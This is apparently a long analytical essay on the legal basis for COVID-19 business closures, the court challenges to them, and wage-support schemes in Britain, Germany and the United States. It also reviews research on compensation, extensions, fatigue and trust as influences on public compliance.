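In Wisconsin, the Republican-controlled legislature sued Andrea Palm, the Democratic governor's health secretary. Palm's first stay-at-home order, on 24 March, relied partly on the governor's emergency declaration. Her second, on 16 April, relied only on her department's own powers and was due to last until 26 May. The Tavern League, which represents bar owners, and the state's main manufacturers' association filed briefs in the case.

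In *Wisconsin Legislature v. Palm* (2020), the Wisconsin Supreme Court held that an order covering everyone in the state is a "rule", which an agency can make only through a procedure that legislators oversee. Palm had argued that a temporary response to one outbreak was not a general rule. The court disagreed by four votes to three, and also found that confining people to their homes and closing businesses went beyond what the law on communicable diseases allowed. Henning and Grosz point out that even the legislature had asked for a short delay so that the health department could write a replacement, but the court ended the order immediately, except for the closure of schools.

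After the Wisconsin Supreme Court struck down the state's stay-at-home order, the Tavern League told its members, "You can OPEN IMMEDIATELY!" Some bars were full the same day, VOA reported. One owner who reopened said his nine employees had not been paid for months. Officials in Dane County, which includes the state capital, quickly used local powers to reimpose most of the restrictions. The governor, Tony Evers, said new state rules could take weeks, by which time the "ship may have sailed", according to the ABA Journal's *Wisconsin Supreme Court strikes down state stay-at-home order issued by health official*.

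The sudden end of the order also let economists measure how much it had been holding businesses back. Guo (2020), in *The Economic Impact of the Wisconsin Supreme Court Ruling*, compared Wisconsin with states where non-essential businesses were still closed. In the two weeks after the ruling, the share of small businesses open rose by 7.8 percentage points more in Wisconsin, and card spending by 3.1 points more. Businesses responded faster than households, but on most measures the ruling closed less than a quarter of the gap with the previous year's activity.

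Some owners evidently wanted to open and could not, so the order did override them. But many of their customers stayed away after it ended, which fits Goolsbee and Syverson's finding that fear kept more people out of shops than the law did. *Sudden lockdown repeals, social mobility, and COVID‐19* (Dave, Friedson and colleagues, 2023) used phone data and compared the state with a weighted combination of other states. It found that the ruling reduced social distancing only slightly and briefly, and it found no effect on the growth of cases in the following month. Both studies may understate the effect of ending every order, because Dane County and some other places kept their own restrictions.

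No other American state ended a stay-at-home order because of a court ruling, according to the Federalist Society's *State Court Docket Watch* (2020). Michigan's governor, Gretchen Whitmer, had already ended hers when she lost in court in October, but many other restrictions on businesses were still in force. The plaintiffs included medical practices that she had barred from performing non-essential procedures, and a patient whose knee replacement they had to postpone.

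Whitmer declared an emergency on 10 March 2020 under two laws, one of which, from 1976, required the legislature's consent after 28 days. She asked for 70 more days, but legislators extended the emergency only to 30 April. That day she ended it and immediately declared it again. All seven justices of the Michigan Supreme Court agreed in *In re Certified Questions from the United States District Court* (2020) that she could not avoid the legislature in this way.

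The justices split four to three over the 1945 law, which had no time limit. The majority held that it gave the governor the legislature's power indefinitely, with only the words "reasonable" and "necessary" to guide her. The dissenters thought those words were as precise as a law about unpredictable emergencies could be. In an order in *Midwest Institute of Health, PLLC v Governor of Michigan*, the court refused to postpone the effect of its decision.

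Whitmer's administration had little need for the delay. On 5 October, three days after the ruling, the Michigan Department of Health and Human Services limited gatherings and bars and required masks under a different law, whose powers dated from after the 1918 influenza pandemic. It announced the order in *MDHHS issues Emergency Order designed to protect the health and safety* (2020). The medical practices and the other businesses in the dispute had won their legal argument, but many owners still faced restrictions the following week.

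The dispute in Spain was over which kind of emergency the government should have declared. Ministers can declare a state of alarm on their own for up to 15 days, but the Congress of Deputies must approve any extension. A state of exception, intended for serious disturbances of public order, requires Congress's approval in advance and allows the government to suspend certain rights. The government declared a state of alarm on 14 March 2020, and it lasted 98 days, according to Euronews' *Spain's first national lockdown order was unconstitutional, rules top court* (2021). On 25 March, 321 deputies voted to extend it, including all 52 from the far-right party Vox. A month later, Vox deputies challenged it in court.

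The Constitutional Court ruled by six votes to five that home confinement had been so general and severe that it suspended freedom of movement, which a state of alarm does not allow. The constitutional lawyers Presno Linera and García Majado explain that the court still upheld the closures of shops, bars and restaurants as severe but proportionate, striking down only a provision that let a minister tighten them without going back to Congress. People could seek a review of lockdown fines, but the ruling gave nobody a claim for compensation from the state.

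The court abandoned its earlier reasoning in November 2024, in a case about a health law in the region of Galicia. It now holds that even a very severe restriction is not a suspension unless the government formally declares one. Dissenting judges objected that ministers could avoid asking Congress in advance by choosing the milder label. Garrido López replies that the milder label protects people more, because judges can still test whether a restriction is proportionate, which they cannot do under a formal suspension. He also notes that constitutional courts in France, Germany, the Czech Republic and Slovakia had upheld comparable measures. Spain's court took more than four years to settle whether the government had used a valid kind of power.

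### Why doubtful authority lasted so long

Governments kept businesses closed on doubtful legal authority for weeks almost everywhere, and for months in many places. How long they could do so depended partly on who sued. Wisconsin's legislature sued directly in the state's highest court and got a ruling in 22 days, while Dolan waited more than six months for a ruling and Vox more than fourteen. Bar owners lack a legislature's access to the highest court, and after a month without customers they have little money for lawyers.

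Governments also changed their rules faster than courts could hear cases. English ministers amended the March regulations four times, then replaced them on 4 July, after the High Court had heard Dolan's case but before it gave judgment. The Court of Appeal called his claim academic, and ruled on the minister's power to make the regulations only because new ones still depended on that power. It added that anyone challenging such rules should sue very soon after they appear.

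That advice is hard to follow, because judges are least willing to overrule health officials early in an epidemic. The appeal judges in Dolan's case said that medical knowledge in March 2020 was uncertain and that balancing health against the economy was a political judgement. In the United States, judges became less deferential within the year. In May 2020 Chief Justice John Roberts cited *Jacobson* when the Supreme Court declined to block California's limits on church services. In November the Court blocked New York's limits, and Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote that *Jacobson* did not justify setting the Constitution aside in a pandemic. Amy Coney Barrett had replaced Ruth Bader Ginsburg between the two decisions, so the shift also reflected a change in the Court's membership.

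Political support mattered as much as the quality of the legal argument. The British and Spanish parliaments kept approving restrictions, so if ministers had lost in court over their choice of law, they would probably have used another one. The governors of Michigan and Wisconsin faced legislatures that wanted the restrictions to end. Whitmer, in Michigan, had a second law to use, but Evers, in Wisconsin, would have needed a rule that legislators could block, and he soon gave up trying to write one.

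From September 2020 the CDC barred landlords across the United States from evicting many tenants who could not pay their rent. It relied on the same 1944 law as its cruise ship order, which mentions measures such as fumigation and pest control. Landlords and estate agents' associations sued. In June 2021 the Supreme Court left the ban in place by five votes to four. Justice Brett Kavanaugh, who cast a deciding vote, wrote that the CDC had exceeded its authority, but that he voted to leave the ban in place because it had only a few weeks left and the time would help officials distribute rental aid. The CDC let the ban expire and then issued a narrower one on 3 August. The Court ended that one 23 days later in *Alabama Association of Realtors v. Department of Health and Human Services*.

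## Paying the firms and workers who were closed

The American eviction ban left landlords without rent from tenants who could not pay. Most rich countries treated the businesses they closed more generously, covering part of the cost of closure with public money. According to the usual explanation of the lockdowns, that money helped make closure possible.

The money could serve three purposes. Relief replaces income that people have already lost, so that they can buy food and pay the rent. Survival money keeps a firm and its staff together so that it can reopen quickly. A government can also use money to persuade people to comply or stop objecting, but it then has to make the offer before they decide. One payment can serve all three purposes, but each favours different recipients. Relief should reach workers whose employers will never reopen, while survival money is wasted on a firm with no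 future. A government seeking consent has to pay whoever can obstruct the closure, even if they are neither poor nor running a viable business.

Business lobbies asked early for money to survive the restrictions. Crepaz and colleagues recount that on 16 March 2020 BusinessEurope, the largest European employers' federation, called for measures to help as many companies as possible survive until the restrictions ended. In making this request, the federation took the restrictions as given.

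### How the schemes worked

Britain had no wage-support scheme on this scale before 2020. Under furlough, the state pays most of the wages of workers whose employer has no work for them, so that they keep their jobs. In Britain, the employer and worker first agreed that the worker would stop working but stay on the payroll. The employer then claimed 80% of the worker's usual pay from HMRC, the tax authority, up to £2,500 a month, and had to pass the money on to the worker. The cap affected anyone earning more than £37,500 a year. To limit fraud, HMRC paid only for people already on a payroll the day before the announcement, which excluded some new recruits.

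At first a furloughed worker cost the employer nothing, because the government also covered the employer's national insurance and minimum pension contributions. The government later asked employers for a share of the cost. For a worker on £28,000 a year, furloughed full time, the employer's monthly bill rose from zero in July 2020 to £197 in August, £430 in September and £664 in October, according to figures in HM Treasury and HMRC's *The Coronavirus Job Retention Scheme final evaluation* (2023). From July employers could bring people back part-time and claim for the hours they did not work.

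Germany already had short-time work, a scheme it had used heavily in the 2009 recession. A firm that runs short of work cuts its employees' hours, even to zero, and notifies the local employment agency. The firm pays normal wages for the hours worked, plus a benefit of 60% of the lost take-home pay, or 67% for parents, and the agency refunds the benefit. Someone who normally takes home €2,000 a month and drops to half time gets roughly €1,000 in wages and €600 in benefit. In March 2020 parliament made firms eligible once a tenth of their staff had lost hours, instead of a third, and had the agency also refund the firms' social insurance contributions. It later raised the benefit for people who stayed on short time for months.

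The United States lent money to firms and then forgave the loans through the Paycheck Protection Program, which Congress created in the relief act of 27 March 2020. *The $800 Billion Paycheck Protection Program* (Autor, Cho and colleagues, 2022) describes the terms. Firms, which in most industries had to have fewer than 500 employees, applied to a bank and declared that the pandemic had affected them substantially. They could borrow up to ten weeks of payroll costs, to a maximum of $10 million. The government would forgive the loan if the firm kept its staff numbers up, did not cut wages by more than a quarter, and spent at least 60% of the money on payroll and the rest on costs such as rent and utilities.

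A firm with ten employees who each cost it $1,000 a week, for example, could borrow $100,000 and would have to spend $60,000 of that on payroll, enough for six weeks. Congress loosened the rules in June, after most of the loans had gone out. A firm no longer had to restore its staff numbers if it could show that lockdown rules prevented it from returning to full activity.

| Scheme | What the state paid for | Jobs covered | Cost |
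|---|---|---|---|
| British furlough | Hours not worked | 11.7 million in all, 8.9 million at the peak | £70 billion |
| German short-time work | Hours not worked | About 6 million at the peak | Over €40 billion in 2020 and 2021 |
| US Paycheck Protection Program | Payroll and some other costs, whether or not work had stopped | Firms with 94% of employment at eligible small employers | About $800 billion |

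None of these schemes paid owners for the profit they lost. A British pub operator with furloughed staff still owed rent. Many pubs did get a grant of up to £25,000 and paid no business rates, the local property tax, for a year.

### What a saved job cost

The cost per job depends on which jobs count. Dividing the British total by every job that furlough supported gives:

£70 billion / 11.7 million ≈ £6,000

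Many of those jobs would have survived without help. HM Treasury and HMRC estimate that the scheme directly protected about 4 million, and on that basis each saved job cost almost three times as much:

£70 billion / 4 million = £17,500

The two departments evaluated their own scheme and judged it good value, with benefits to society about four times its costs. They estimated that only 4.7% of the money went to employers who may not have needed it. That is hard to reconcile with their estimate that only about a third of the supported jobs were at risk, although some of the other workers might have kept their jobs on much lower pay. Error and fraud accounted for about another 5%. A fifth of the employers who used furlough said they would otherwise have closed permanently.

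The American programme cost far more per job. Autor and colleagues used payroll records to compare firms just below the 500-employee eligibility limit with firms just above it. Employment in the two groups fell in parallel until the loans began. A month later it had fallen by about 4% less in the eligible firms, but by September the difference had gone. From this they estimate that the $510 billion lent in 2020 saved 1.98 million job-years (one person employed for one year), at $258,000 each. Including the loans' larger effect on very small firms lowers the estimate to $169,000. The average saved job paid about $58,000 a year, including benefits.

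The British figure is per job and the American one is per year of work, so they are not directly comparable. But even if each protected British job would otherwise have been lost for only three months, the cost would be £70,000 per job-year, or about $90,000 at the exchange rates of the time, still well below either American estimate.

The gap arose mainly because Britain and Germany paid for lost hours, while the United States paid almost any small firm that asked. Autor and colleagues defend this choice, arguing that the United States, unlike other rich countries, had no existing system for tracking hours and topping up pay, so designing a better-targeted programme would have delayed the money. Speed probably did matter, since the 2021 loans had no detectable effect on employment even though they went mainly to firms that had lost revenue.

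### Whether pay changed what people did

If compensation encouraged compliance, people should have been more willing to stay at home when their lost wages were replaced. Bodas and Peleg (2020), in *Income assurances are a crucial factor in determining public compliance*, asked Israeli adults whether they would obey a medical official's instruction to self-quarantine, first assuming that the state would compensate them for lost wages and then assuming that it would not.

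In the last week of February 2020, when Israel had five confirmed cases, 94% of respondents said they would comply if compensated and under 57% if not. In the third week of March, with 677 cases, the figures were 95.5% and 71.4%. More people were willing to comply unpaid as the danger grew, so fear seems to have partly substituted for compensation. Later surveys, reported in *Public conformism with health regulation is crumbling*, show willingness falling along with worry. By January 2022, worry had reached its lowest level, and only 81% said they would comply if paid and 38% if not.

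These figures probably overstate the effect of pay. Asking the same person both questions in a row invites a contrast, and respondents who want compensation have a reason to say that it matters. Even without pay, only about 11% refused outright in February, and most of the others who dropped out of the "yes" group were undecided. The samples were also small, at just over 500 people per round, and only about a quarter of those invited took part.

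People also do less than they say they will. *Adherence to the test, trace, and isolate system in the UK* (Smith, Potts and colleagues, 2021) reports surveys in which about 70% of people without symptoms said they would isolate fully if they developed them. Among people who did have symptoms in the winter of 2020–21, only 42.5% said they had stayed home for the full ten days. The most common reason for leaving the house was shopping for food or medicine, but going to work was also among the most common, at 16%. If Israelis fell short of their stated intentions to a similar degree, both of Bodas and Peleg's figures are too high, and the true effect of pay could be larger or smaller than the gap between them.

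Phone data avoid this problem by recording where people went. Aminjonov, Bargain and Bernard (2021), in *Gimme Shelter. Social Distancing and Income Support in Times of Pandemic*, used Google's figures for visits to workplaces in 729 regions of Africa, Latin America and Asia between February and September 2020. They compared poorer and richer regions of the same country on the same day. In simplified form, their model is:

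workplace visits = β × (poorer region × stay-at-home order) + γ × (poorer region × order × income support) + region effect + country-and-day effect

The last term accounts for anything that affected a whole country on a given day, such as alarming national news. Visits are on a scale where 100 is the level before the pandemic. The estimate of β is 5.2, so after an order, visits to workplaces fell by 5.2 points less in poorer regions than in richer ones, likely because poorer people could not afford to stop working. The estimate of γ is −3.3, so the gap shrank by nearly two-thirds, to about 1.9 points, where the government paid income support.

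Trips to grocers and pharmacies showed no such pattern, which suggests that the effect came from the need to earn. The effect was clear in Africa but absent in Latin America, where poorer regions had hardly lagged behind to begin with. Aminjonov and colleagues counted official advice to stay at home as an order. Governments also did not introduce support at random. If support tended to arrive just as the virus was reaching poorer regions, fear may explain some of the extra caution there.

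How a government pays also matters, because cash without conditions pays people the same whether they stay in or go out. The United States sent most adults $1,200 from 17 April 2020 without requiring them to stay at home. *Financial relief policy and social distancing during the COVID-19 pandemic* (Hsiao, Ko and Zhou, 2022) found that Americans moved around more after that date, especially at weekends, and suggests that people went out shopping with the money. Its method treats every day from 17 April onwards as a payment day for everyone, so it can't separate the effect of the payments from that of warmer weather, boredom or states reopening.

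This research is about workers and the public, not the owners of closed businesses. A street vendor in Lagos is both a worker and an owner, so Aminjonov and colleagues' result probably covers some very small firms. None of the research shows whether a German restaurant chain would have defied a closure order without short-time work.

### Orders that came before the money

The order of events in the United States shows that governments there did not have to pay businesses before closing them. Many governors had ordered closures by 23 March, four days before the relief act became law, and banks made no loans under it until April. However, Congress had been negotiating in public for more than a week, so owners could reasonably expect some help.

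On 20 March the British government ordered pubs and restaurants to close, and Johnson's chancellor, Rishi Sunak, announced the furlough scheme. Employers could not apply until 20 April, so for a month they had to pay their staff out of savings or borrowing, or ask them to wait. If the announcement helped to secure consent, it was because employers believed the money would come. Germany's parliament had eased the rules on short-time work on 13 March, a few days before most of the country's restaurants and shops closed.

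India gave firms and workers very little support during its lockdown. Two days after the lockdown began, the government announced a package worth about 0.8% of GDP, mostly food and small cash transfers, including 500 rupees a month (about $7) for some 200 million women. On 29 March it ordered employers to keep paying full wages during the closure, which made closed firms fund relief for their own workers. Employers challenged the order in the Supreme Court, and the government dropped it in May. By then millions of migrant workers had lost their income, and many had set off on foot for their home villages.

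India shows that a government can close most of an economy without compensating those affected, at least for some weeks, if it is willing to let workers and owners bear the loss. Aminjonov and colleagues' results suggest that this reduces compliance, since people who need the day's wages keep looking for work. Compensation may therefore have mattered less for issuing the orders than for getting people to obey them and keeping them in force.

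### Greater Manchester

The clearest case of a government bargaining over how much to pay for a closure came in October 2020. England then had three tiers of local restrictions. In the top tier, pubs and bars that did not serve substantial meals had to close, and households could not mix indoors or outdoors. Ministers could impose a tier by regulation, but they wanted local leaders to agree first. Lancashire and the Liverpool City Region had agreed, but Greater Manchester, with 2.8 million people, had not.

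Andy Burnham, Greater Manchester's Labour mayor, objected mainly to the level of financial support. The spring furlough scheme had paid 80% of wages, but its planned replacement would pay workers in closed venues only two-thirds. On 18 October, Burnham wrote that the two sides had failed to agree on the restrictions and "crucially on the financial support" to go with them (*Mayor's letter to the Prime Minister and Party Leaders*, 2020). He and other local leaders had costed a package at £15 million a month. By 20 October, they would accept £65 million, but ministers would not go above £60 million (LabourList, *Burnham says this fight is not over*, 2020).

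The gap of £5 million came to less than £2 per resident, or ten days of the support Burnham wanted. The talks still collapsed, and Johnson announced that the restrictions would begin that Friday anyway. McGauran (2020) reports in *Greater Manchester will move into Tier 3 as talks collapse* that Johnson said he could not make a deal "out of kilter" with those for Liverpool and Lancashire. The small sum mattered because an extra £5 million for Manchester would have given the areas that had already settled a reason to ask for more, and every area still to be closed a reason to hold out.

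At first the government mentioned only £22 million for the region. The next day Johnson said the region would still get the £60 million, but through the boroughs rather than the mayor, according to PoliticsHome's *Boris Johnson Claims Greater Manchester Will Get An Extra £60m*. Ministers therefore paid roughly what they had offered without getting the agreement they had sought in return.

Burnham wanted money in return for his consent, but he could not veto the closure. Withholding consent only delayed it by several days and embarrassed ministers. He was also an elected politician bargaining for his region, so the dispute is only indirect evidence of what pub owners would have accepted. Both sides were also speaking to the public. PoliticsHome reported that Robert Jenrick, the communities secretary, blamed Burnham for being unwilling to act. In *Greater Manchester tier 3 rules*, the former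 Labour minister John Denham (2020) called the episode a "performative stand-off" that reflected how centralised England is.

Burnham soon got much of what he had asked for. On 31 October Johnson announced a second national lockdown, and the Treasury raised the furlough payment back to 80% for the whole country. To many people in the north of England, it looked as though ministers were willing to pay 80% only once London had to close too.

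### What closed firms could claim in court

Governments seldom had a legal duty to pay. The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids the government to take private property for public use without just compensation, and many closed businesses argued that the orders were such a taking. Courts usually find a taking when the state physically occupies property or permanently destroys its value. In other cases they weigh the size of the loss, what the owner could reasonably have expected and the purpose of the measure.

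Claims over temporary closures usually fail this test. In 2002 the Supreme Court held that a 32-month ban on building around Lake Tahoe was not automatically a taking, because the land would recover its value once the ban ended. Pennsylvania's highest court relied on that case in April 2020, in *Friends of Danny DeVito v. Wolf*, when it rejected a claim by businesses closed by the governor. On this reasoning, a restaurant that has to shut for three months of a ten-year lease has lost 2.5% of its time there, even if those months bankrupt it. Most other American courts reached the same result. Landlords have had more success against the eviction ban. In 2024 a federal appeals court let their claim go ahead, because the ban had forced them to keep housing tenants they wanted to evict.

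In Germany, the owner of a hotel and restaurant in Brandenburg, who had already received €60,000 in emergency aid, sued the state for about €27,000. The Federal Court of Justice rejected his claim in March 2022. German infection law compensates individuals whom officials bar from working because they may be infectious, and the court refused to extend it to healthy businesses closed by a general order. It said helping them was a matter for the legislature. The decision is understandable on fiscal grounds, since a right to full compensation would have applied to every closed business in the country.

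British firms had more success claiming on their insurance. When Johnson advised people on 16 March 2020 to avoid pubs but did not order them to close, owners complained that this ruined their trade and left them unable to claim. Most business policies covered only losses that followed physical damage, but some also covered an outbreak of disease nearby or an official restriction on the premises. The Financial Conduct Authority, the financial regulator, brought a test case on a sample of these policies. In January 2021 the Supreme Court ruled largely in the policyholders' favour.

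The insurers had argued that the pandemic would have kept customers away in any case, so they should pay only for the extra loss that the closure caused. Goolsbee and Syverson drew the same distinction between the effects of fear and of the law. The judges rejected the insurers' argument for these contracts because the closure and the loss of customers had the same underlying cause, which the policies did not exclude. They also held that a clear official instruction could count as a restriction before it had the force of law. Insurers eventually paid out more than £1 billion.

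The policyholders won because their insurers had promised cover by contract. The state had made no comparable promise to closed firms, and what it paid was mostly a political choice. In March 2020, those firms therefore could not deter ministers by threatening to claim compensation. A company subject to a later emergency order in these countries, including an AI developer, would start from much the same position.

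### Who got the American money

American politicians chose to spread the money widely. Autor and colleagues found that only 23% to 34% of the $510 billion that the Paycheck Protection Program lent in 2020 paid wages for jobs that would otherwise have disappeared. The rest went to owners and shareholders, or to landlords, banks and suppliers whom the firms might not otherwise have paid. Because richer households own most businesses, an estimated 72% of the money went to the richest fifth of households and less than 3% to the poorest fifth. In January 2021 Congress added a tax break on the loans worth about $100 billion, most of which went to the same people.

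The loans were poorly aimed as compensation for closed businesses. An accountancy firm whose staff worked from home could get the same loan as a restaurant that had to shut, and areas with a worse initial slump did not get noticeably more money. Firms with existing bank relationships, which tended to be larger, also got their money sooner.

The lack of targeting looks less like a failure if the programme's purpose was to buy employers' consent. Nearly every small employer received money within a few months, including those best placed to complain to a member of Congress. Autor and colleagues don't argue that Congress intended this, and they blame the lack of targeting on haste and missing administrative systems. But a programme that pays almost every owner leaves few of them with a reason to campaign against it. Each dollar also did less for the economy than a dollar of enhanced unemployment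 benefits, which gave nearly twice the boost, according to the Congressional Budget Office estimates that Autor and colleagues cite.

Britain made a similar mistake on a smaller scale with its grants for the self-employed. The National Audit Office's *Delivery of employment support schemes in response to the COVID-19 pandemic* cites an HMRC analysis that found £3.5 billion, or 18% of the money paid in the first three rounds, went to people whose turnover had risen. The government later made claimants declare that the pandemic had hurt their business, and claims fell sharply.

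### Airlines

The American relief act set aside $25 billion to pay the wages of passenger airline staff and made up to $25 billion more available to airlines in loans. In return, airlines could not lay off workers or cut their pay rates before the end of September 2020, and had to limit executive pay and stop buying back their shares. When the ban on layoffs and pay cuts expired, American Airlines and United put more than 30,000 workers on unpaid leave. Congress then provided two more rounds of wage support, which brought the total to $54 billion.

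This money was meant to keep the airlines from going bankrupt. Planes, trained pilots and landing rights are hard to reassemble after a bankruptcy, and governments wanted airlines to be ready when travel resumed. The money can't have bought the airlines' agreement to the border closures, because President Trump announced restrictions on travel from Europe on 11 March, more than two weeks before the relief act.

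Germany pursued the same aim at a much lower final cost. In June 2020 it arranged a €9 billion rescue package of loans and investments for Lufthansa, including a 20% stake in the company. Lufthansa repaid what it had drawn by the end of 2021, and the government sold its shares the following year at a profit of about €760 million. Ryanair, a competitor, challenged the rescue in the European courts.

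Many American restaurants had received Paycheck Protection loans, but they had no fund of their own until March 2021, when Congress created one with $28.6 billion. About 278,000 restaurants, bars and similar businesses applied, and the money ran out after about 101,000 had received grants.

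## Temporary measures, their extension and reopening

Congress created the restaurant fund a year after the first closures. In March 2020 most governments had spoken of closures lasting weeks. According to the usual explanation of the lockdowns, this promise gave firms a reason to wait rather than fight. The promise became less convincing each time a government extended a closure.

### What ends a temporary measure

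A measure is temporary if it is due to end on a set date, when a condition such as a fall in infections is met, or when it is no longer renewed. The difference matters to a closed firm because ministers must justify extending a closure past a set date, but if the closure lasts until they think a condition is met, they can prolong it by doing nothing.

The White House's *15 Days to Slow the Spread*, issued on 16 March 2020, was a list of recommendations and did not itself close any businesses. President Trump soon talked of reopening the country by Easter, 12 April. Michigan Public (2020) reported that as the 15 days ran out, the United States passed China in reported cases and he stopped mentioning Easter. On 29 March he extended the guidelines to 30 April because "we just felt it would be too soon" to lift them, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Federal social distancing guidelines to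 be extended to April 30, Trump says* (2020). He then let them lapse, but this did not reopen any businesses, because governors had issued the closure orders.

*The Health Protection (Coronavirus, Restrictions) (England) Regulations 2020* required the health secretary to review the restrictions at least every 21 days, and to end any restriction as soon as he considered it no longer necessary. Many people in Britain remember a three-week lockdown that the government kept extending, but three weeks was only the longest time allowed between reviews. The health secretary judged whether a restriction was still necessary, and the regulations set no number of cases or deaths at which he had to end it. A separate clause would have ended the restrictions after six months, but pubs reopened before then, after 15 weeks.

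*The Health Protection (Coronavirus, Restrictions) (England) (No. 4) Regulations 2020* imposed England's second lockdown on 5 November and expired after 28 days, as scheduled. New regulations replaced them the same day, and in the areas with the strictest rules, pubs and restaurants could still sell only takeaways.

Most powers in the Coronavirus Act 2020 were due to expire after two years under a sunset clause, a provision that ends a law or power on a set date unless it is renewed. The House of Commons also voted every six months on whether to keep them. If MPs refused, ministers had 21 days to end the powers under section 98 of the Act.

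Fowler (2021), in *Coronavirus Act renewal*, explains that ministers offered these votes as a concession to MPs who wanted an earlier end date. Each time, MPs had to keep or reject all the temporary powers together. They renewed the powers by 330 votes to 24 in September 2020, after a debate limited to 90 minutes. In March 2021 they renewed them by 484 to 76, after debating the motion together with three other coronavirus items for three and a half hours. Neither vote could have reopened pubs, because ministers had made the lockdown rules under the Public Health Act of 1984, which had no sunset clause. Of the 513 sets of coronavirus regulations that ministers had laid before Parliament by October 2021, only 26 used the Coronavirus Act.

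Ireland's parliament put a sunset clause in the law that included the power to order a lockdown. According to Prospect's *Coronavirus and parliament*, the law's emergency health powers would lapse after 9 November 2020 unless both houses voted to continue them, which they did. A sunset clause gives opponents of a closure a fixed day on which to defeat it, but they still need a majority.

### When a closure lasts longer than people expected

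The Italian government first announced a national lockdown until 3 April 2020. On 1 April it extended the lockdown to 13 April, and on 10 April it extended it again to 3 May. For *Expectations, reference points, and compliance with COVID-19 social distancing measures*, Briscese, Lacetera and colleagues (2023) surveyed about 900 Italians in each of three rounds, in mid-March, early April and late April.

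The researchers first reminded people of the official end date and asked when they thought the lockdown would really end. They then described, in random order, extensions of a few weeks, a few months and an indefinite period. People said whether each extension would lead them to isolate more, carry on as before, or isolate less or perhaps stop following the rules.

Most people said they would keep isolating as much as before, however long the extension. The share who would isolate less or might break the rules rose from 12.4% for an extension of a few weeks to 19.5% for an indefinite one. The share who would isolate more stayed at about 17%.

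Reactions also depended on what people had expected. Briscese and colleagues estimated a ratio, controlling for the length of the extension, the survey round and personal characteristics:

ratio = (reducing ÷ carrying on, if the extension is longer than expected) / (reducing ÷ carrying on, if it is as expected)

The ratio of people planning to isolate less to those planning to carry on as before was 1.5 times as high when an extension was longer than expected as when it matched expectations, and 2.0 times as high when it was much longer. For example, if 15 people planned to isolate less for every 70 who planned to carry on when an extension matched expectations, about 30 would do so when it was much longer. The increase was greatest, at about 2.7 times, among people who had believed the official date. An extension shorter than expected made little difference.

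The survey randomized the order of the three extensions, which prevents one kind of bias, but it did not randomize people's expectations. People who expected a quick end may simply have been less worried about the virus. The first round of the survey also asked about fear of infection, and controlling for it barely changed the results. The effect shrank but did not disappear when the model included people's expectations separately. The survey also measured only what people intended to do, which may differ from what they did.

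Phone data fit the survey's results. Italians kept their distance from one another after the first extension, which almost everyone had expected, and began to mix more after the second. By late April nearly 40% of respondents believed the lockdown would end on the official date, compared with under 3% in March, so an extension could disappoint more of them. Cases were also falling by then and the weather was improving.

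Briscese and colleagues suggest that governments should warn people early that a lockdown may be extended and say what would trigger an extension. However, a German experiment summarised in *Understanding public support for COVID-19 pandemic mitigation measures over time* found that a longer duration reduced people's acceptance of a lockdown more than wider restrictions did. A government that promises a three-week lockdown therefore gets more support at first than one that announces a long closure, but risks losing that support if it extends the lockdown.

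Neither study surveyed business owners, who have a more practical reason to care about when a closure ends. A café with enough savings for six weeks' rent can survive a four-week closure but not a three-month one. If the closure is extended, an owner who would have waited for the announced date may start to campaign against it, or open illegally, once the savings run out.

### Fear and fatigue

As deaths fell, people had less reason to stay away from others or to want businesses closed. British officials reported over 800 deaths a day at the April 2020 peak and fewer than 100 by early July. A Dutch study of 20,475 people between December 2020 and March 2022, *Understanding the dynamics and interplay of public support and adherence*, found that support for most measures broadly rose and fell with the severity of the epidemic and the strictness of the rules. People's reported behaviour changed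 much less, so some evidently kept following rules that they supported less than before. The study covered personal measures such as distancing and masks, so it is only indirect evidence about support for closing shops.

Fatigue is a different explanation, since people could tire of restrictions even while the danger stayed the same. Petherick, Goldszmidt and colleagues (2021), in *A worldwide assessment of changes in adherence to COVID-19 protective behaviours*, looked for signs of fatigue in surveys of 238,797 people in 14 countries and phone data from 124 countries. They compared each later month with the first month of compulsory measures, controlling for how strict the rules were. The table shows the changes on a five-point scale.

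| Behaviour | After 5–6 months | After 7–8 months |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding gatherings | −0.68 | −0.54 |
| Avoiding going out | −0.54 | −0.46 |
| Wearing a mask | +0.73 | +0.99 |

The phone data followed the same curve as the two distancing measures. After five to six months, visits to shops and places of entertainment were about 19 percentage points higher than expected from the rules alone, and they later fell slightly.

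Distancing recovered a little in the autumn, whereas growing exhaustion alone should have kept it declining. Most of that recovery disappears when the analysis adjusts for deaths, online searches about COVID-19 and the weather, so it was probably a response to renewed danger. The earlier decline remains after the same adjustment, which means falling deaths can't fully explain it. Petherick and colleagues think fatigue may have contributed, along with the burden of staying at home, weaker enforcement and growing confidence that one could go out safely, but they don't claim to know how much each mattered.

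Other researchers doubted that fatigue was important. Michie and West (2020), in *The concept of “fatigue” in tackling covid-19*, wrote in October that Britain had not yet seen a fall in compliance that could be called fatigue. *Development and validation of the pandemic fatigue scale* provides better evidence that fatigue exists. In an experiment with 1,584 people, making participants feel more demotivated reduced their intention to follow health advice. This shows that fatigue can weaken compliance, but not how much it did so in 2020.

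Whatever its cause, the decline in distancing made closure orders more costly for businesses. If fear of the virus had already cut a bar's weekly takings from $10,000 to $4,000, a closure order cost it only the remaining $4,000 a week. Once customers were willing to spend $8,000 a week, the same order cost it twice as much. By the summer, many owners who had lost little to the law in April had much more to gain from fighting it.

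### Trust, party and unequal burdens

Officials who broke their own rules gave people another reason to ignore the rules. On 22 May 2020 British newspapers reported that Dominic Cummings, Johnson's chief adviser, had driven 420 km to his family's estate during the lockdown with his child and his wife, who was thought to have COVID-19. Cummings did not resign, and ministers defended him.

*The Cummings effect* (Fancourt, Steptoe and Wright, 2020) analysed 220,755 survey responses from 40,597 people between 24 April and 11 June. People in England rated their confidence in the government's handling of the pandemic from 1 to 7. Their confidence fell from the day the story about Cummings appeared, dropped fastest around his televised statement three days later, and had not recovered by mid-June. People in Scotland and Wales, who rated their own governments, showed no similar fall. Confidence in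 the health service showed no similar fall either, which makes a general change of mood an unlikely explanation.

The effect on behaviour is less certain. Compliance was falling before the story, and over the next three weeks the gap between England and the other two nations widened. But England had begun to relax its rules on 13 May while Scotland and Wales held back, so some of the gap may reflect different rules. The government's plan of 11 May had already given 4 July as the earliest date for pubs to reopen, so the scandal can't explain that timing.

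Petherick and colleagues found that distancing declined about as steeply in countries where people trusted their institutions as elsewhere, but less steeply where people trusted one another.

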